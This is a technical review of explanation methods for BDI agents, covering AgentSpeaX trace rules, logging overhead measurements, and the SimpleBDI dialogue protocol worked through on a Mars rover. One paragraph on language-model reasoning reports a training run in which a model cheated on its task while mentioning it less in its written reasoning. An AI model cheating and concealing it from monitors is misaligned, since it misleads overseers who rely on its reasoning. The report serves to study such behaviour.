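| Desire | The agent adopted a plan for this goal, and the action belongs to that plan or to one below it. | When the agent chose the plan |
| Belief, from a precondition | The action needed this to be true, and no earlier step had guaranteed it. | When the agent acted |
| Belief, from a context condition | The condition of a plan above the action held. | When the agent chose the plan |
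| Belief, from an alternative | Another plan for the same goal had a condition that did not hold. | When the agent chose the plan |
| Valuing | Another plan also applied, and the agent preferred the chosen one. | When the agent chose the plan |

The second rule depends on a filter that writes the precondition as a list of alternatives, deletes from each one the facts that earlier steps had already established, and returns what is left.

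The published procedure seems to have a gap when there is more than one alternative. Suppose a robot can pay by card or in cash, and an earlier step gave it a card. The filter deletes the card, which leaves that alternative empty, so it skips it and returns the other one. The robot would then explain that it believed it had cash, even if it had none. Winikoff and colleagues describe the filter's output as sound but not always minimal. It is sound in that having cash would be enough to pay, but this doesn't mean the agent believed it had cash. A simple fix is for the filter to return nothing if earlier steps fully cover any one alternative.

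The explainer is a separate program written in the logic language Prolog. In the full design, the agent first sends the explainer its plan library and any known preconditions and effects of actions. Then, each time the agent acts or takes up a goal, it sends a message with the time and its current beliefs. The explainer builds the trace from these messages and uses it to answer why-questions. Adding the explainer doesn't alter the agent's reasoning, so it shouldn't change which plan the agent picks.

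In the published diagram, the message about a new goal doesn't include the name of the plan the agent chose, so the explainer has to infer the plan by matching the goal and beliefs against the plan library. This should work when the beliefs determine the choice, but an agent that sometimes chooses at random would also need to send the plan's name.

### Why did the robot pick up the garbage at time 2?

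Winikoff and colleagues demonstrate the explainer on a cleaning robot adapted from one of Jason's examples. It has two plans for checking the slots on its grid:

```
checkslot_rec:   if there is no garbage here,
                 move to the next slot and check again
checkslot_base:  if there is garbage here,
                 pick it up and carry it to the disposal point
```

In the trace, the robot moves to the next slot at time 1, picks up garbage at time 2, moves towards the disposal point at time 3 and drops the garbage at time 4. Asked why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, the explainer returns eight factors. Here `r1` is the robot, `ccond` marks a context condition that held, and `ncond` marks the condition of a plan that the robot couldn't use:

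| Output | In words |
|---|---|
| `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1` | At time 1, there was no garbage where I was. |
| `desire checkslot_rec@1` | So I was moving on and checking again. |
| `ccond garbage(r1)@2` | At time 2, there was garbage where I was. |
| `desire checkslot_base@2` | So I was dealing with the garbage in this slot. |
| `desire carry_to@2` | I wanted to carry it to the disposal point. |
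| `desire take@2` | I wanted to take it. |
| `desire ensure_pick_rec@2` | I wanted to make sure I picked it up. |
| `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2` | I couldn't use the plan for moving on, which requires that there be no garbage. |

The answer includes both garbage and no garbage, which would be a contradiction without the times. It includes the belief from time 1 because the first plan ended by starting another check, so the robot was still carrying out that plan when it found the garbage. The last line of the output means that the condition failed, though it looks like a contradiction even with the times. It adds little to the third line, since the garbage was the reason the robot couldn't use the plan for moving on.

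These rules could produce very long answers. Each empty slot adds one belief and one desire, so if the robot had passed 20 empty slots before finding garbage, the answer would have 46 factors, 40 of them about empty slots. Winikoff's debugging method avoids this by giving the nearest choice point and letting the programmer ask for earlier ones. A builder could similarly show the factors from time 2 first.

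### Why Jason agents rarely have preferences to report

Winikoff and colleagues introduce the kinds of factor with an imagined cleaning robot that says it preferred taking the garbage to the bin over continuing to explore. The actual output has eight factors, and none of them is a preference. The robot had only one plan it could use at time 2, because the plan for moving on requires that there be no garbage.

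Jason checks plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first that applies, so the robot wouldn't have weighed two plans against each other even if both had applied. The version of AgentSpeaX for Jason therefore explains a choice by citing the conditions that failed for earlier plans, as with the `sone` goals in the coffee tree. It reports a valuing only if someone has supplied information about preferences.

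This can leave out part of the answer. Suppose the programmer put the garbage plan first and let the plan for moving on apply everywhere. At time 2, both plans would apply, and the robot would pick up the garbage because that plan came first. The answer would include the belief that there was garbage, but not why the robot didn't move on, because no earlier plan had failed and no preference was recorded.

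Programmers may well put the plans they consider most important first, in which case the order expresses a preference. The general AgentSpeaX rules allow an explainer to treat it that way. But the order may just reflect when each plan was written, and the trace doesn't show which is true. A programmer who wants the agent to report preferences should record them explicitly, for example as a priority on each plan.

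### What the method assumes

AgentSpeaX relies on three technical assumptions. Each action or other step must appear in only one plan instance, or the programmer has to give the copies different names. The explainer uses preconditions and effects only where someone has stated them, and Jason programs usually don't include them. It can trace only simple rules for inferring beliefs, such as that a room with debris in it is dirty, and not recursive rules or rules that depend on the absence of a belief.

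Winikoff and colleagues say that these assumptions may add unnecessary factors to an explanation or leave out detail, but never make it incorrect. Apart from the problem with the filter, this seems plausible for the cases they cover. However, they leave for future work plans triggered by a change of belief, which are common in BDI programs. The beer robot, for instance, starts its task when it gains the belief that its owner has asked for beer. An explanation that can't trace the robot's actions back to that request leaves out the part the owner would most easily recognise.

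Explaining failed plans also needs more work. The paper says its explanations remain faithful when plans fail, but none of its five rules produces a factor like "I tried this and it failed", and the case study contains no failed plan. The 2017 debugging definitions cover failure, so a builder could borrow their treatment of it.

In the case study, the robot's trace came from a real run in Jason, but the researchers translated it into Prolog by hand. They say that software could do this and that only a lack of time kept them from writing it. The example therefore shows that the rules give a sensible answer from a correct trace, but not that the whole process works, from running the agent to explaining its actions. The explainer could not detect a mistake in the translation, whether a person or a program made it.

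### Collecting the trace in practice

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a program can produce its log, explicit and implicit. With explicit logging, the developer decides what to record and adds statements to the program. With implicit logging, the platform records everything of a given kind. Yan and colleagues prefer implicit logging for explanations because the traces are uniform and the developer has nothing extra to write. The developer also doesn't have to guess which questions people will ask.

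The tool behind the cleaning robot's trace works implicitly. Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces*, a companion paper to AgentSpeaX, extended the two Jason classes that run an agent's reasoning, so a programmer only has to select the extended versions. They log percepts, events, the plans considered and every selection. A shortened extract from the robot's third reasoning cycle looks like this:

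```
12:05:25  cycle starts   beliefs: pos(r1,0,0), pos(r2,1,1)
12:05:25  perceive       pos(r1,1,0), pos(r2,1,1), garbage(r1)
12:05:25  select event   +pos(r1,1,0)
12:05:25  select event   +garbage(r1)
12:05:25  cycle ends
```

Every entry in the log has the same clock time because a whole cycle takes less than a second. An explainer therefore needs the order of the entries or a step number to put events in sequence. AgentSpeaX uses a step number.

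Ancona and colleagues want one log to serve several purposes. A monitor that checks whether an agent follows its specification needs only the sequence of events, while an explainer also needs the beliefs and plans behind them. Traces take a lot of resources because of this extra information.

### What logging costs

In 2017, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, measured the cost for four GOAL agents playing the fast-moving shooting game Unreal Tournament 3. They compared several levels of logging, with ten one-minute runs of each. The figures are averages for all four agents together:

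| What the log contains | Reasoning cycles per minute | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Percepts and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The above, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The above, plus positions in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state each time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Logging only the changes, along with positions in the code, took up about 10% of the agents' cycles. Logging the complete state took up about 90% and needed roughly 75 times as much storage. A debugger can rebuild any earlier state from the changes, and going through a whole one-minute run took about half a second. By comparison, similar debuggers for languages such as Java slowed programs down by a factor of 2 to 300. Recording agents adds less overhead because the log needs only their high-level decisions.

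These numbers don't transfer directly to AgentSpeaX, and nobody has published measurements for it. Jason agents also have plans and intentions that the log must record. In the published design, the agent sends its beliefs with every action and goal, which seems closer to the method with more overhead than to the one with less. Sending only the changes in beliefs would probably avoid most of that overhead.

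Slowing an agent down can also change what it does. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a page from the GOAL project, notes that in a real-time system the agent may need longer to decide on its next action. Koeman and colleagues tested whether logging had this effect, using 84 single-agent and 42 three-agent programs that students had written to move coloured blocks. In almost 23,000 runs, the same failures occurred with and without logging. The number of runs needed to reproduce them didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.43). This is good evidence for the block-moving task, but they didn't repeat the test in the shooting game, where a 10% slowdown seems more likely to matter.

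The same experiment shows why rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a log. For the three-agent programs, it took 11 runs on average to see all the known failures again, and in a few cases about 300. An investigator without a log may therefore be unable to reproduce an accident.

### Beliefs and choices that come from learned models

A trace covers only what the interpreter handled, so if a neural network supplies the belief that the fridge is empty, an explanation based on the trace can go back no further than that belief. The agent's own checks may do little to catch an error in it. In the standard design that Agiollo and Omicini describe, a belief revision function checks that new percepts don't logically conflict with existing beliefs. A misread image can easily pass this check, because the belief that the fridge is empty may not contradict anything else the agent believes.

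The robot could still explain faithfully why it ordered beer. But if the owner asked why it believed the fridge was empty, it could only say that its vision system reported this. Storing the image, along with the network's version and confidence, would at least let someone investigate the mistake later.

Sometimes the learned model picks the action itself. Ancona and colleagues built a prototype agent that learns to navigate an office. The BDI program works out which neighbouring areas the agent can enter, and a neural network gives each a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from going there. Their design calls for logging the values of all the valid options, so that the agent can explain that it went one way because that option had the higher value.

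The log should also show whether the agent used those values, because during training it sometimes picks a valid move at random to explore. When the agent did use them, the explanation correctly reports the comparison that decided the move, but it doesn't explain why the network gave one room a higher value than another.

### Plans and reasoning written by language models

Some newer agents have a language model write plans while they run. Winikoff and colleagues warn that this may make actions harder to trace because generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure. For instance, the rules for alternatives compare the chosen plan with others for the same goal, but when a plan is newly generated there may be no others. The model may also produce a different plan the next time. A builder should therefore save the full text of each generated plan and the request that produced it. The trace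 can then show that the agent followed the plan, but not why the model wrote it that way.

The written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer may not give the real reason for an action, although Ancona and colleagues include it among their examples of a trace. A BDI log comes from the interpreter, which can make an entry every time it selects a plan. Written reasoning comes from the model itself, and training can change what the model mentions without changing what it does to the same extent. In a small Google training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, words associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from the part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

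A BDI log can also be incomplete, but usually because someone chose not to record something, and a builder can find out what is missing by reading the logging code. If a model generates a plan along with reasons for it, the agent can pass those reasons on, but it should label them as generated by the model and keep them separate from the beliefs and choices in the trace.

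## Running a question-and-answer dialogue between a person and the agent

Even with a complete trace, an agent can't tell which of its reasons a person needs to hear. If a Mars rover stops short of its drilling site, the person watching may be wrong about only one thing, such as the state of the ground. That mistake would be hard to find in a list of everything the rover believed. Dennis and Oren designed their dialogue to find it by comparing the person's version of events with the agent's.

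### Why two versions of the same run differ

Suppose two observers agree on an agent's plans, priorities, starting beliefs and percepts. If both apply the agent's rules correctly, they will predict the same run, unless the agent has to choose at random between tied plans. So if observers disagree about which plan the agent chose or whether it moved, they must also disagree about at least one of those inputs.

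When one participant is the agent itself and its trace is accurate, every disagreement comes from a mistake in the other participant's understanding. Dennis and Oren treat finding that mistake as a form of explanation. They also allow dialogues in which two outsiders discuss a third agent, but these show only where the two disagree, not who is right. Xu later used "why?" and "why not?" questions in a similar way to find discrepancies between users and rule-based reasoning systems.

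The dialogue always starts with an action, because actions are the only part of a running agent that people can see from outside. It then works backwards:

```
action  <- the plan that contained it
plan    <- the beliefs in its guard
belief  <- a percept, or an earlier plan that added it
```

A percept ends the chain, because it comes from outside the agent and the agent has nothing further to say about it.

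### SimpleBDI, the language behind the dialogue

Dennis and Oren defined the dialogue for SimpleBDI, which has just enough features to count as a BDI language. Each plan has a guard (their name for the context condition), a list of beliefs to add or remove, at most one action, and a priority. The rover's whole program is four plans, labelled P1 to P4 here, with priorities in brackets:

```
P1 (4)  take_sample
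          -> -take_sample, +goal_at_location

P2 (4)  safe_terrain, at_start, goal_at_location
          -> -at_start, +at_waypoint, do(move1)

P3 (2)  safe_terrain, at_waypoint, goal_at_location
          -> -at_waypoint, +at_location,
             -goal_at_location, +goal_take_sample,
             do(move2)

P4 (1)  at_location, goal_take_sample
          -> -goal_take_sample, do(drill)
```

For example, P3 applies when the rover believes that the terrain is safe, that it is at the waypoint, and that it has the goal of reaching the sampling location. The rover then makes its second move and updates its beliefs to match.

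SimpleBDI reduces the reasoning cycle to three stages. The agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, selects the applicable plan with the highest priority, and executes that plan's belief updates and action. If no guard holds, it selects an empty plan, which does nothing. In the 2021 version of the language, the agent chose among applicable plans by their order. Numeric priorities came a year later.

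Each stage takes one time step, so the agent perceives at times 0, 3 and 6, selects at 1, 4 and 7, executes at 2, 5 and 8, and so on. The trace in the 2022 paper shows each plan and action one row later, but the paper's sample dialogue uses the time of the stage in which they happened. The dialogue's times are easier to use by hand.

SimpleBDI has no separate category for goals. A programmer writes a goal as a belief with a name like `goal_take_sample`, and plans add and remove it. If the goal only has to set off some activity, the plan that responds to it can remove it, as P4 does when it drills. A goal that should last until something becomes true needs its own plan for removing it:

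```
at_location, goal_at_location -> -goal_at_location
```

Dennis and Oren describe `goal_at_location` as a goal of this lasting kind, but P3 drops it in the same step that starts the move. P3 also adds the belief that the rover has arrived. If the wheels slipped, the rover would still believe it was at the sampling location and would start drilling in the wrong place. An investigator could discover this through the dialogue, because the rover would trace its belief about its location to P3 rather than to a percept.

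A sequence of two actions needs two plans, linked by the kind of placeholder belief mentioned earlier:

```
G           -> +first_done, do(a1)
first_done  -> -first_done, do(a2)
```

The priorities must keep other plans from running in between. Someone who asks why the agent did `a2` must then ask about `first_done`, and then about the plan that added it, before the agent mentions the real condition, `G`.

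Priorities also replace the ability to pursue several intentions at once. For example, a robot that must be able to interrupt a journey can have an escape plan that ranks above its movement plan. As soon as it believes it is in danger, it selects the escape plan.

Because of these workarounds, Dennis and Oren think that most programs in languages like Jason could be translated into SimpleBDI. They expect it to be harder to translate the resulting dialogue back into terms that make sense to someone who knows the original program. Winikoff and colleagues object that the dialogue relies on machinery that runs alongside the agent instead of using the agent's execution directly. This hardly matters for an agent written in SimpleBDI, because the answers come from its own trace, but for a Jason agent someone has to translate both the program and the trace, and a mistake in either translation could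 make the answers unfaithful.

### What each participant keeps

Each participant keeps three records. Like a trace, each record has a place at every time step for beliefs, the selected plan, percepts and the action.

| Record | Symbol | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Own trace | M | What this participant thinks happened |
| Learned record | O | What the other participant has said is in their trace |
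| Ruled-out record | O with a bar | What the other participant has said is not in their trace |

The learned and ruled-out records start empty. When one participant makes a claim, the other adds it to their records, and neither participant's own trace changes during the dialogue. For example, if the human says that the terrain was safe, the rover records that the human thinks so but doesn't start to believe it.

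The ruled-out record is necessary because a belief missing from the human's learned record of the rover may be one that the rover holds but has not mentioned. Only an explicit denial shows that the two traces differ.

The rules also require honesty, so participants can claim only what is in their own trace and deny only what is missing from it. Unlike in a debate, nobody can win by hiding a weak point, though participants can leave out something nobody asked about.

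### The seventeen moves

A move is one permitted utterance. The eight questions and assertions stay open until a suitable reply closes them. The other nine moves are closed from the start. The dialogue ends when no open moves are left. Nobody may repeat a move. There are no fixed turns, so a participant can give the beliefs in a guard one at a time or all together. In the tables below, A is an action, P and Q are plans, B is a belief, and T and U are times, with U later than T.

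Five of the moves are questions:

| Move | In words | What it may follow | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `why(not A, T)` | Why didn't the agent do A at T? | Nothing, since it opens the dialogue | `did`, or the question `why(A, T)` in return |
| `why(A, T)` | Why did the agent do A at T, or why should it have? | Nothing, or `why(not A, T)` | `didnt`, or a claim that the agent selected a plan containing A one step earlier |
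| `why(P, T)` | Why did the agent select P at T? | A claim that it selected P | A claim for every belief in P's guard |
| `why(B, T)` | Why did the agent believe B at T? | A claim that it believed B | The percept or the plan that added B |
| `why(not B, T)` | Why didn't the agent believe B at T? | A denial that it believed B | The percept or the plan that removed B |

Asking a question doesn't commit the speaker to anything, so it doesn't change anyone's records. In the 2022 version, each participant's opening question must be the only one of its kind about that action, so nobody can ask why the rover didn't drill at 11 and then ask why it didn't drill at 14.

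The second row has two readings because a "why not?" question often gets a question in reply. If the rover never made a move, it has no plan to cite as the reason, so it asks why the human expected the move. The human then has to supply the plan.

The rules let a participant question a plan or belief that the other has claimed. In one passage, Dennis and Oren say that someone who asks about a belief must hold it too, but their table of conditions requires only that the other participant has claimed it. The table's condition makes more sense, since people mostly want to question claims they doubt.

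Three moves are assertions:

| Move | In words | What it may follow | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert(P, T)` | The agent selected P at T. | A question about an action or belief, or a claim that the agent selected a different plan at T | A question about P, an acceptance, a rival plan, `not_in_library` or `precedence` |
| `assert(B, T, U)` | The agent believed B from T to U. | A question about a plan with B in its guard | A question about B, an acceptance or a denial |
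| `assert(not B, T, U)` | The agent did not believe B from T to U. | A claim that the agent believed B up to U | A question about the denial, or an acceptance |

The first two add the plan or belief to the listener's learned record, and the third adds the belief to the ruled-out record. If the question was about an action, a plan offered as an answer must contain that action, and if it was about a belief, the plan must add or remove that belief.

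When a participant counters one plan with another, the listener should also record that the speaker has ruled out the first plan. The published table of effects instead records the new plan as ruled out, which would mean that the speaker had both claimed and denied it. This seems to be a misprint, which anyone implementing the table should correct.

A claim about a belief has to cover the whole period during which the agent held it. The other participant can then deny the claim for part of that period, for example by agreeing that the terrain was safe at first but not later. The first participant can respond only by accepting the denial or asking for its cause. Otherwise the two could keep contradicting each other without either having to give a reason.

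There is also an acceptance for each kind of assertion:

```
accept(P, T)          I agree that the agent selected P at T.
accept(B, T, U)       I agree that it believed B from T to U.
accept(not B, T, U)   I agree that it did not believe B then.
```

A participant may accept a statement only if it matches their own trace. An acceptance needs no reply, and it updates the listener's records just as an assertion would, so both participants then know that they agree on that point. Dennis and Oren note that nobody should ever need to accept a denial that the agent held a belief. Such a denial always answers a claim that the agent did hold it, and whoever made that claim can't honestly agree that it was false.

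The other six moves close a line of questioning by stating something that the participants can't usefully discuss further:

| Move | In words | What it may follow | What the listener records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `did(A, T)` | The agent did do A at T. | `why(not A, T)` | A, as learned |
| `didnt(A, T)` | The agent did not do A at T. | `why(A, T)` | A, as ruled out |
| `not_in_library(P)` | I know of no such plan. | A claim that the agent selected P | P, as ruled out |
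| `precedence(P, Q)` | P comes before Q. | Claims for both P and Q at the same time | The ranking, as learned |
| `percept(+B, T)` | A percept added B at T. | `why(B)` | B, as learned |
| `percept(-B, T)` | A percept removed B at T. | `why(not B)` | B, as ruled out |

The first four moves end the dialogue. The percept moves close only the branch that led to them, so the participants may still have other beliefs to discuss. The 2022 version also lets a participant use the last move at time 0 for a belief that the agent never had. Otherwise, participants could not answer a question about why such a belief was missing, because no percept or plan had removed it.

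Anyone running the protocol by hand needs to be careful with dates. Under the formal rules, a percept at one time explains a belief at the next, but the sample dialogue gives both the same date. The published tables are also inconsistent about whether a question about a belief should refer to the start or the end of the period in the claim. The start is the better choice because that is when something happened to change the belief, and the sample dialogue uses it.

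### Five kinds of disagreement

After the dialogue, each participant compares their own trace with the two records about the other. A disagreement can be about any of five things:

| Subject | How a participant recognises it |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The other participant has claimed a belief that is missing from my trace, or denied one that is in it. |
| Plan library or priorities | The other has used a plan I don't know, doesn't know one that I have, or ranks two plans differently. |
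| Plan executed | The other says that the agent selected a different plan at that time, or rules out the one in my trace. |
| Percepts | The other says that different information reached the agent at that time. |
| Action | The other says that the agent did something different, or denies an action in my trace. |

For beliefs, the exact rule is:

```
disputed beliefs at time T =
    learned beliefs that are not in my own trace at T
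  + ruled-out beliefs that are in my own trace at T
```

An empty place in the learned record never counts as a disagreement, so a participant can't find a disagreement just by noticing that the other hasn't mentioned something.

One cause often produces several disagreements. If the rover received a percept that the human doesn't know about, the two may also disagree about a belief, a plan and an action. An explanation should give the earliest disagreement, because the rest follow from it.

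As published, the protocol can't detect a disagreement about percepts. The test compares the percepts in a participant's own trace with those in the learned record, but the percept moves update only the record of beliefs. An implementation that followed the tables exactly would report a disagreement about whether the terrain was safe, but wouldn't identify the percept on which the participants differed. To fix this, a builder can make the percept moves update the record of percepts as well.

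### The rover's normal run

If nothing goes wrong, the rover takes four rounds of perceiving, selecting and executing to collect its sample:

| Times | Percepts | Plan | Action | Beliefs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | `take_sample`, `at_start`, `safe_terrain` | P1 | None | `at_start`, `safe_terrain`, `goal_at_location` |
| 3–5 | None | P2 | `move1` | `at_waypoint`, `safe_terrain`, `goal_at_location` |
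| 6–8 | None | P3 | `move2` | `at_location`, `safe_terrain`, `goal_take_sample` |
| 9–11 | None | P4 | `drill` | `at_location`, `safe_terrain` |

Only one plan applies in each round, so the priorities make no difference here.

Suppose a person asks why the rover made its second move at time 8. The rover answers that it selected P3 at time 7. When the person asks why, the rover gives the three beliefs in the guard of P3. It had believed since time 0 that the terrain was safe, since time 2 that it had the goal of reaching the location, and since time 5 that it was at the waypoint.

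The person could accept all three and stop there. But if they ask why the rover believed it was at the waypoint, the rover answers that it had selected P2 at time 4, and that P2 added that belief. They can then ask in turn about P2, the goal in its guard, and P1, which added the goal. The chain ends at time 0, when the rover received the message to take a sample.

The person decides how far back to go, which Davies and Esfandiari count as a strength of this approach. But they also point out that it may take many questions to reach the fact that matters. Even in this short program, someone who asked about the second move would have to go back through two plans, P3 and P1, to reach the original message. With a real agent, they might have to go through dozens.

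### Why the rover stopped at the waypoint

In Dennis and Oren's worked example, the rover gets to the waypoint but doesn't move on. The human expected it to do so at time 17. This run starts later than the one in the table, but the plans are the same. The two versions agree up to time 14:

| Time | The human's version | The rover's version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The rover believes the terrain is safe. | The same |
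| 11 | It gains the goal of reaching the location. | The same |
| 14 | It moves to the waypoint. | The same |
| 15 | Nothing new happens. | A percept removes the belief that the terrain is safe. |
| 16 | It selects P3. | No plan applies, so it selects the empty plan. |
| 17 | It makes its second move. | It does nothing. |

The dialogue below has twelve moves, and neither participant can see the other's column. The original calls the rover's goal `goal_move_to_location`, but the program calls it `goal_at_location`, the name used throughout here.

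| Step | What happens | What the listener now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human asks why the rover didn't make its second move at 17. | Nothing new |
| 2 | The rover asks why it should have. | Nothing new |
| 3 | The human says that it selected P3 at 16. | The rover knows that the human has P3 at 16. |
| 4 | The rover asks why it would have selected P3. | Nothing new |
| 5 | The human says that it had been at the waypoint since 14. | The rover knows that the human has `at_waypoint` from 14 to 16. |
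| 6 | The rover agrees. | The human knows that they agree about `at_waypoint`. |
| 7 | The human says that it had had the goal of reaching the location since 11. | The rover knows that the human has `goal_at_location` from 11 to 16. |
| 8 | The rover agrees. | The human knows that they agree about `goal_at_location`. |
| 9 | The human says that it had believed the terrain was safe since 6. | The rover knows that the human has `safe_terrain` from 6 to 16. |
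| 10 | The rover says that it had not believed this since 15. | The human knows that the rover rules out `safe_terrain` at 15 and 16. |
| 11 | The human asks why it stopped believing this at 15. | Nothing new |
| 12 | The rover says that a percept removed the belief at 15. | The human knows what caused the change. |

All the moves are now closed. The rover's question at step 2 closed the human's opening question, and P3 closed the rover's question. The human's question about the terrain closed the rover's denial, and the percept closed that question.

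Each participant finds the disagreement at time 16 by applying the rule for disputed beliefs. The human's own trace has `at_waypoint`, `goal_at_location` and `safe_terrain`. The rover has agreed to the first two and denied the third, so the human finds `safe_terrain` in the ruled-out record. The rover finds the same disagreement because its learned record has all three beliefs, but its own trace lacks `safe_terrain`.

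The participants don't end up with the same information, though. The rover also knows that they disagree about the plan at time 16, because the human claimed P3. The human has no record of what the rover selected, because the rover never said. This isn't a problem here, because once the human knows that the terrain belief was gone by time 15, they can conclude that P3 could not have applied at 16 and that the rover had no reason to move.

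The explanation can't go back further than the percept, as with the beer robot's belief about the fridge. The protocol has no move for answering a human who asks whether there was a rock or a slope, or whether a camera failed.

### How a different reply changes the result

At step 10, the rules also allowed the rover to ask why the human thought the terrain was safe. The human would have answered that they believed it because of a percept at time 6. That answer is true in both versions, and it would have closed the last open move. The rover would then know that they disagreed about the terrain at 15 and 16, but the human's original question would remain unanswered.

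A builder can avoid this by having the agent deny any claim its trace contradicts before asking where the claim came from. The rules don't require this order, and someone who tested only the printed example would not notice the problem.

Other mistakes by the human would end the dialogue differently. Suppose the human thought the rover needed only to be at the waypoint and have the goal, whatever the terrain. At step 3, the human would name a version of P3 without `safe_terrain` in its guard. The rover would reply that it has no such plan, and the dialogue would end after four moves. The human would know that the mistake was about the rover's program, but would still have to find out what the real plan requires.

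If the human had the right plans but expected a different one to come first, the dialogue could end with a `precedence` move. If the human had missed the rover's second move, the rover would reply at step 2 that it did move at 17. The dialogue's last move depends on what the human got wrong, which a fixed explanation of the rover's behaviour could not take into account.

The same dialogue is demanding for the human, who has to name a plan, its guard and the time at which each belief began. This was easy in the example because the "human" was a second program. Dennis and Oren had two software agents run the rover's plans with different percepts, then compared their actions to find something to ask about. A real operator would probably say only "I thought the ground was fine". The builder would need software to turn that remark into a claim about `safe_terrain` and work out which plan the operator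 had in mind.

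## What the dialogue guarantees and where the guarantees stop

The rover dialogue could have ended without an answer if the rover had replied differently at one step. For dialogues that follow the rules in general, Dennis and Oren proved that an open move can always be answered, that every dialogue ends within a limited length, and that a disagreement over an action can be traced to its source. The proofs assume ideal participants, and some of them no longer hold when two plans have the same priority.

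### Why there is always a reply and always an end

Most of the results depend on the honesty rule, which lets participants claim only what is in their own trace. The listener should therefore never record anything false about the speaker.

Dennis and Oren prove that a reply always exists by finding a legal answer to each move that can be open. If someone asks why the agent did an action, the other participant either doesn't have that action in their trace and can say so, or has it and can name the plan that contained it. The participant can explain the plan because the agent could not have selected it unless its guard held. They can explain a belief because the agent starts with no beliefs, so a percept or a plan must have added it.

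The proof does not seem to cover guards that require a belief to be absent. SimpleBDI allows such guards. For example, the beer robot's plan for ordering beer requires that the robot not believe there is beer in the fridge. But the published rules let a participant deny a belief only in reply to a claim that the agent held it. Read literally, they give the robot no way to cite the missing belief when someone asks why it chose to order beer. A builder can fix this by also allowing denials in answer to questions about plans.

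Every dialogue ends because the answers move back in time, from action to plan to belief. At time 0 there are only percepts, which need no further explanation. The only move that doesn't go back in time is countering a plan with a different plan for the same time, and this can't go on for long because each trace has only one plan at each selection.

### How long a dialogue can get

Dennis and Oren describe the length of a dialogue as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the guards, meaning that it should not explode as the program grows. The formula in their proof doesn't support this:

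```
O(g^(T*k))

g = number of beliefs in a plan's guard
T = number of time steps
k = number of plans in the library
```

This limit grows exponentially with the size of the library because `T` and `k` are in the exponent. The derivation treats the dialogue as a tree in which each question about a plan leads to at most `g` branches. It counts a move once for every branch that reaches it, even though the rules forbid repeating a move.

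Counting only distinct moves gives a much lower limit. Each participant has one plan per selection, so there are at most two claims about plans for each selection in the run. Each of these claims can receive one reply. If the reply is a question, up to `g` claims about beliefs follow, and each of those can lead to a denial, a question about the denial, and a percept. (If the answer is a plan instead of a percept, the count already includes it.) There are also up to two opening questions and one final move:

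```
most moves possible = 3 + 2s(2 + 4g)

s = number of plan selections, about T/3
```

For the rover dialogue about time 17, there are six selections and at most three beliefs in a guard, so the limit is 171 moves. The published formula gives a limit of 3 to the power of 68, or about 3 × 10^32. The actual dialogue took 12 moves.

The claim that the length is polynomial is therefore correct. The limit grows roughly with `g` times `T` and doesn't depend on the size of the library, because participants can cite only plans in their traces. The product of `g`, `T` and `k` also limits the rate of growth, but more loosely. The limit doesn't guarantee that a dialogue will be short enough for a person. For a four-plan program it is 171 moves, which allows the long chains of questions that Davies and Esfandiari warn about.

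### What the root-cause result promises

In the most important result, Dennis and Oren show that when two participants' traces have different actions at the same time, there is a dialogue between them that ends with a plan that one of them doesn't know, a ranking of two plans, or a percept.

The proof relies on the fact that participants with the same plans, rankings and inputs will predict the same run. If the plans and rankings match, a different action must come from a different belief. The beliefs differ because of a percept or an earlier plan, and the same argument applies to the earlier plan.

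This guarantees that a suitable dialogue exists, but the participants may not have it. In the alternative rover dialogue, the rover asked where the human's belief about the terrain came from. That dialogue also ended with a percept, but both participants already agreed on it.

Rankings can mislead in the same way. Suppose the rover also had a low-priority waiting plan that needed no beliefs, and selected it when the terrain became unsafe. The human claims P3, the plan for the second move, and the rover counters with the waiting plan. The human may then reply that P3 ranks higher, which is true in both libraries but ends the dialogue before either of them has mentioned the terrain.

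The result also requires the participants to have noticed a difference in actions. If they differ only about a belief that never affected what the agent did, they have no disputed action to start from. If their traces are identical, they will not find a disagreement through dialogue.

### Asking only about what you do not believe

Without further guidance, participants can at many points ask about any belief in a guard, including those they already share. Dennis and Oren admit that many of the dialogues therefore contain digressions that would seem redundant to a person. They generated a large number of dialogues and published two that seemed to make sense, so the rover dialogue isn't typical output.

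Participants can have either of two aims, which call for different strategies. In a disagreement dialogue, they want to find out where their versions differ, while in a confirmatory dialogue they want to check that they have reasoned in the same way.

For disagreement dialogues, Dennis and Oren add a condition to each kind of question:

| Question | When a participant may ask it |
|---|---|
| Why didn't the agent do A? | Their own trace has A at that time. |
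| Why did the agent do A? | Their own trace does not have A at that time. |
| Why did the agent select P? | Their own trace has a different plan at that time. |
| Why did the agent believe B? | In their own trace, it did not believe B then. |
| Why didn't the agent believe B? | In their own trace, it did believe B then. |

A participant must ask a permitted question whenever there is one, choosing at random if there are several. The participant always has a legal reply, even when the strategy rules out a question. For example, a participant who cannot ask about a belief can accept the claim, or deny it if the belief ended too early.

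The published rover dialogue follows this strategy, which also prevents the unhelpful reply. The human claims that the rover believed the terrain was safe from time 6 to time 16. Because the rover did believe this at 6, it may not ask why and must instead say that it stopped believing it at 15. This works only if questions refer to the start of the period in a claim. If they refer to the end, the strategy makes the rover ask why the terrain was safe at 16. The human can cite only the percept from time 6, but the rules require a cause from just before 16, so the question stays open.

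Under this strategy, a question also reveals that the asker disagrees, but the listener doesn't record the disagreement. In a related dialogue from *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, by Xu, Collenette and colleagues, a participant who is asked why something is true notes that the asker doesn't believe it. A builder could add the same rule to the BDI protocol if both participants follow the strategy.

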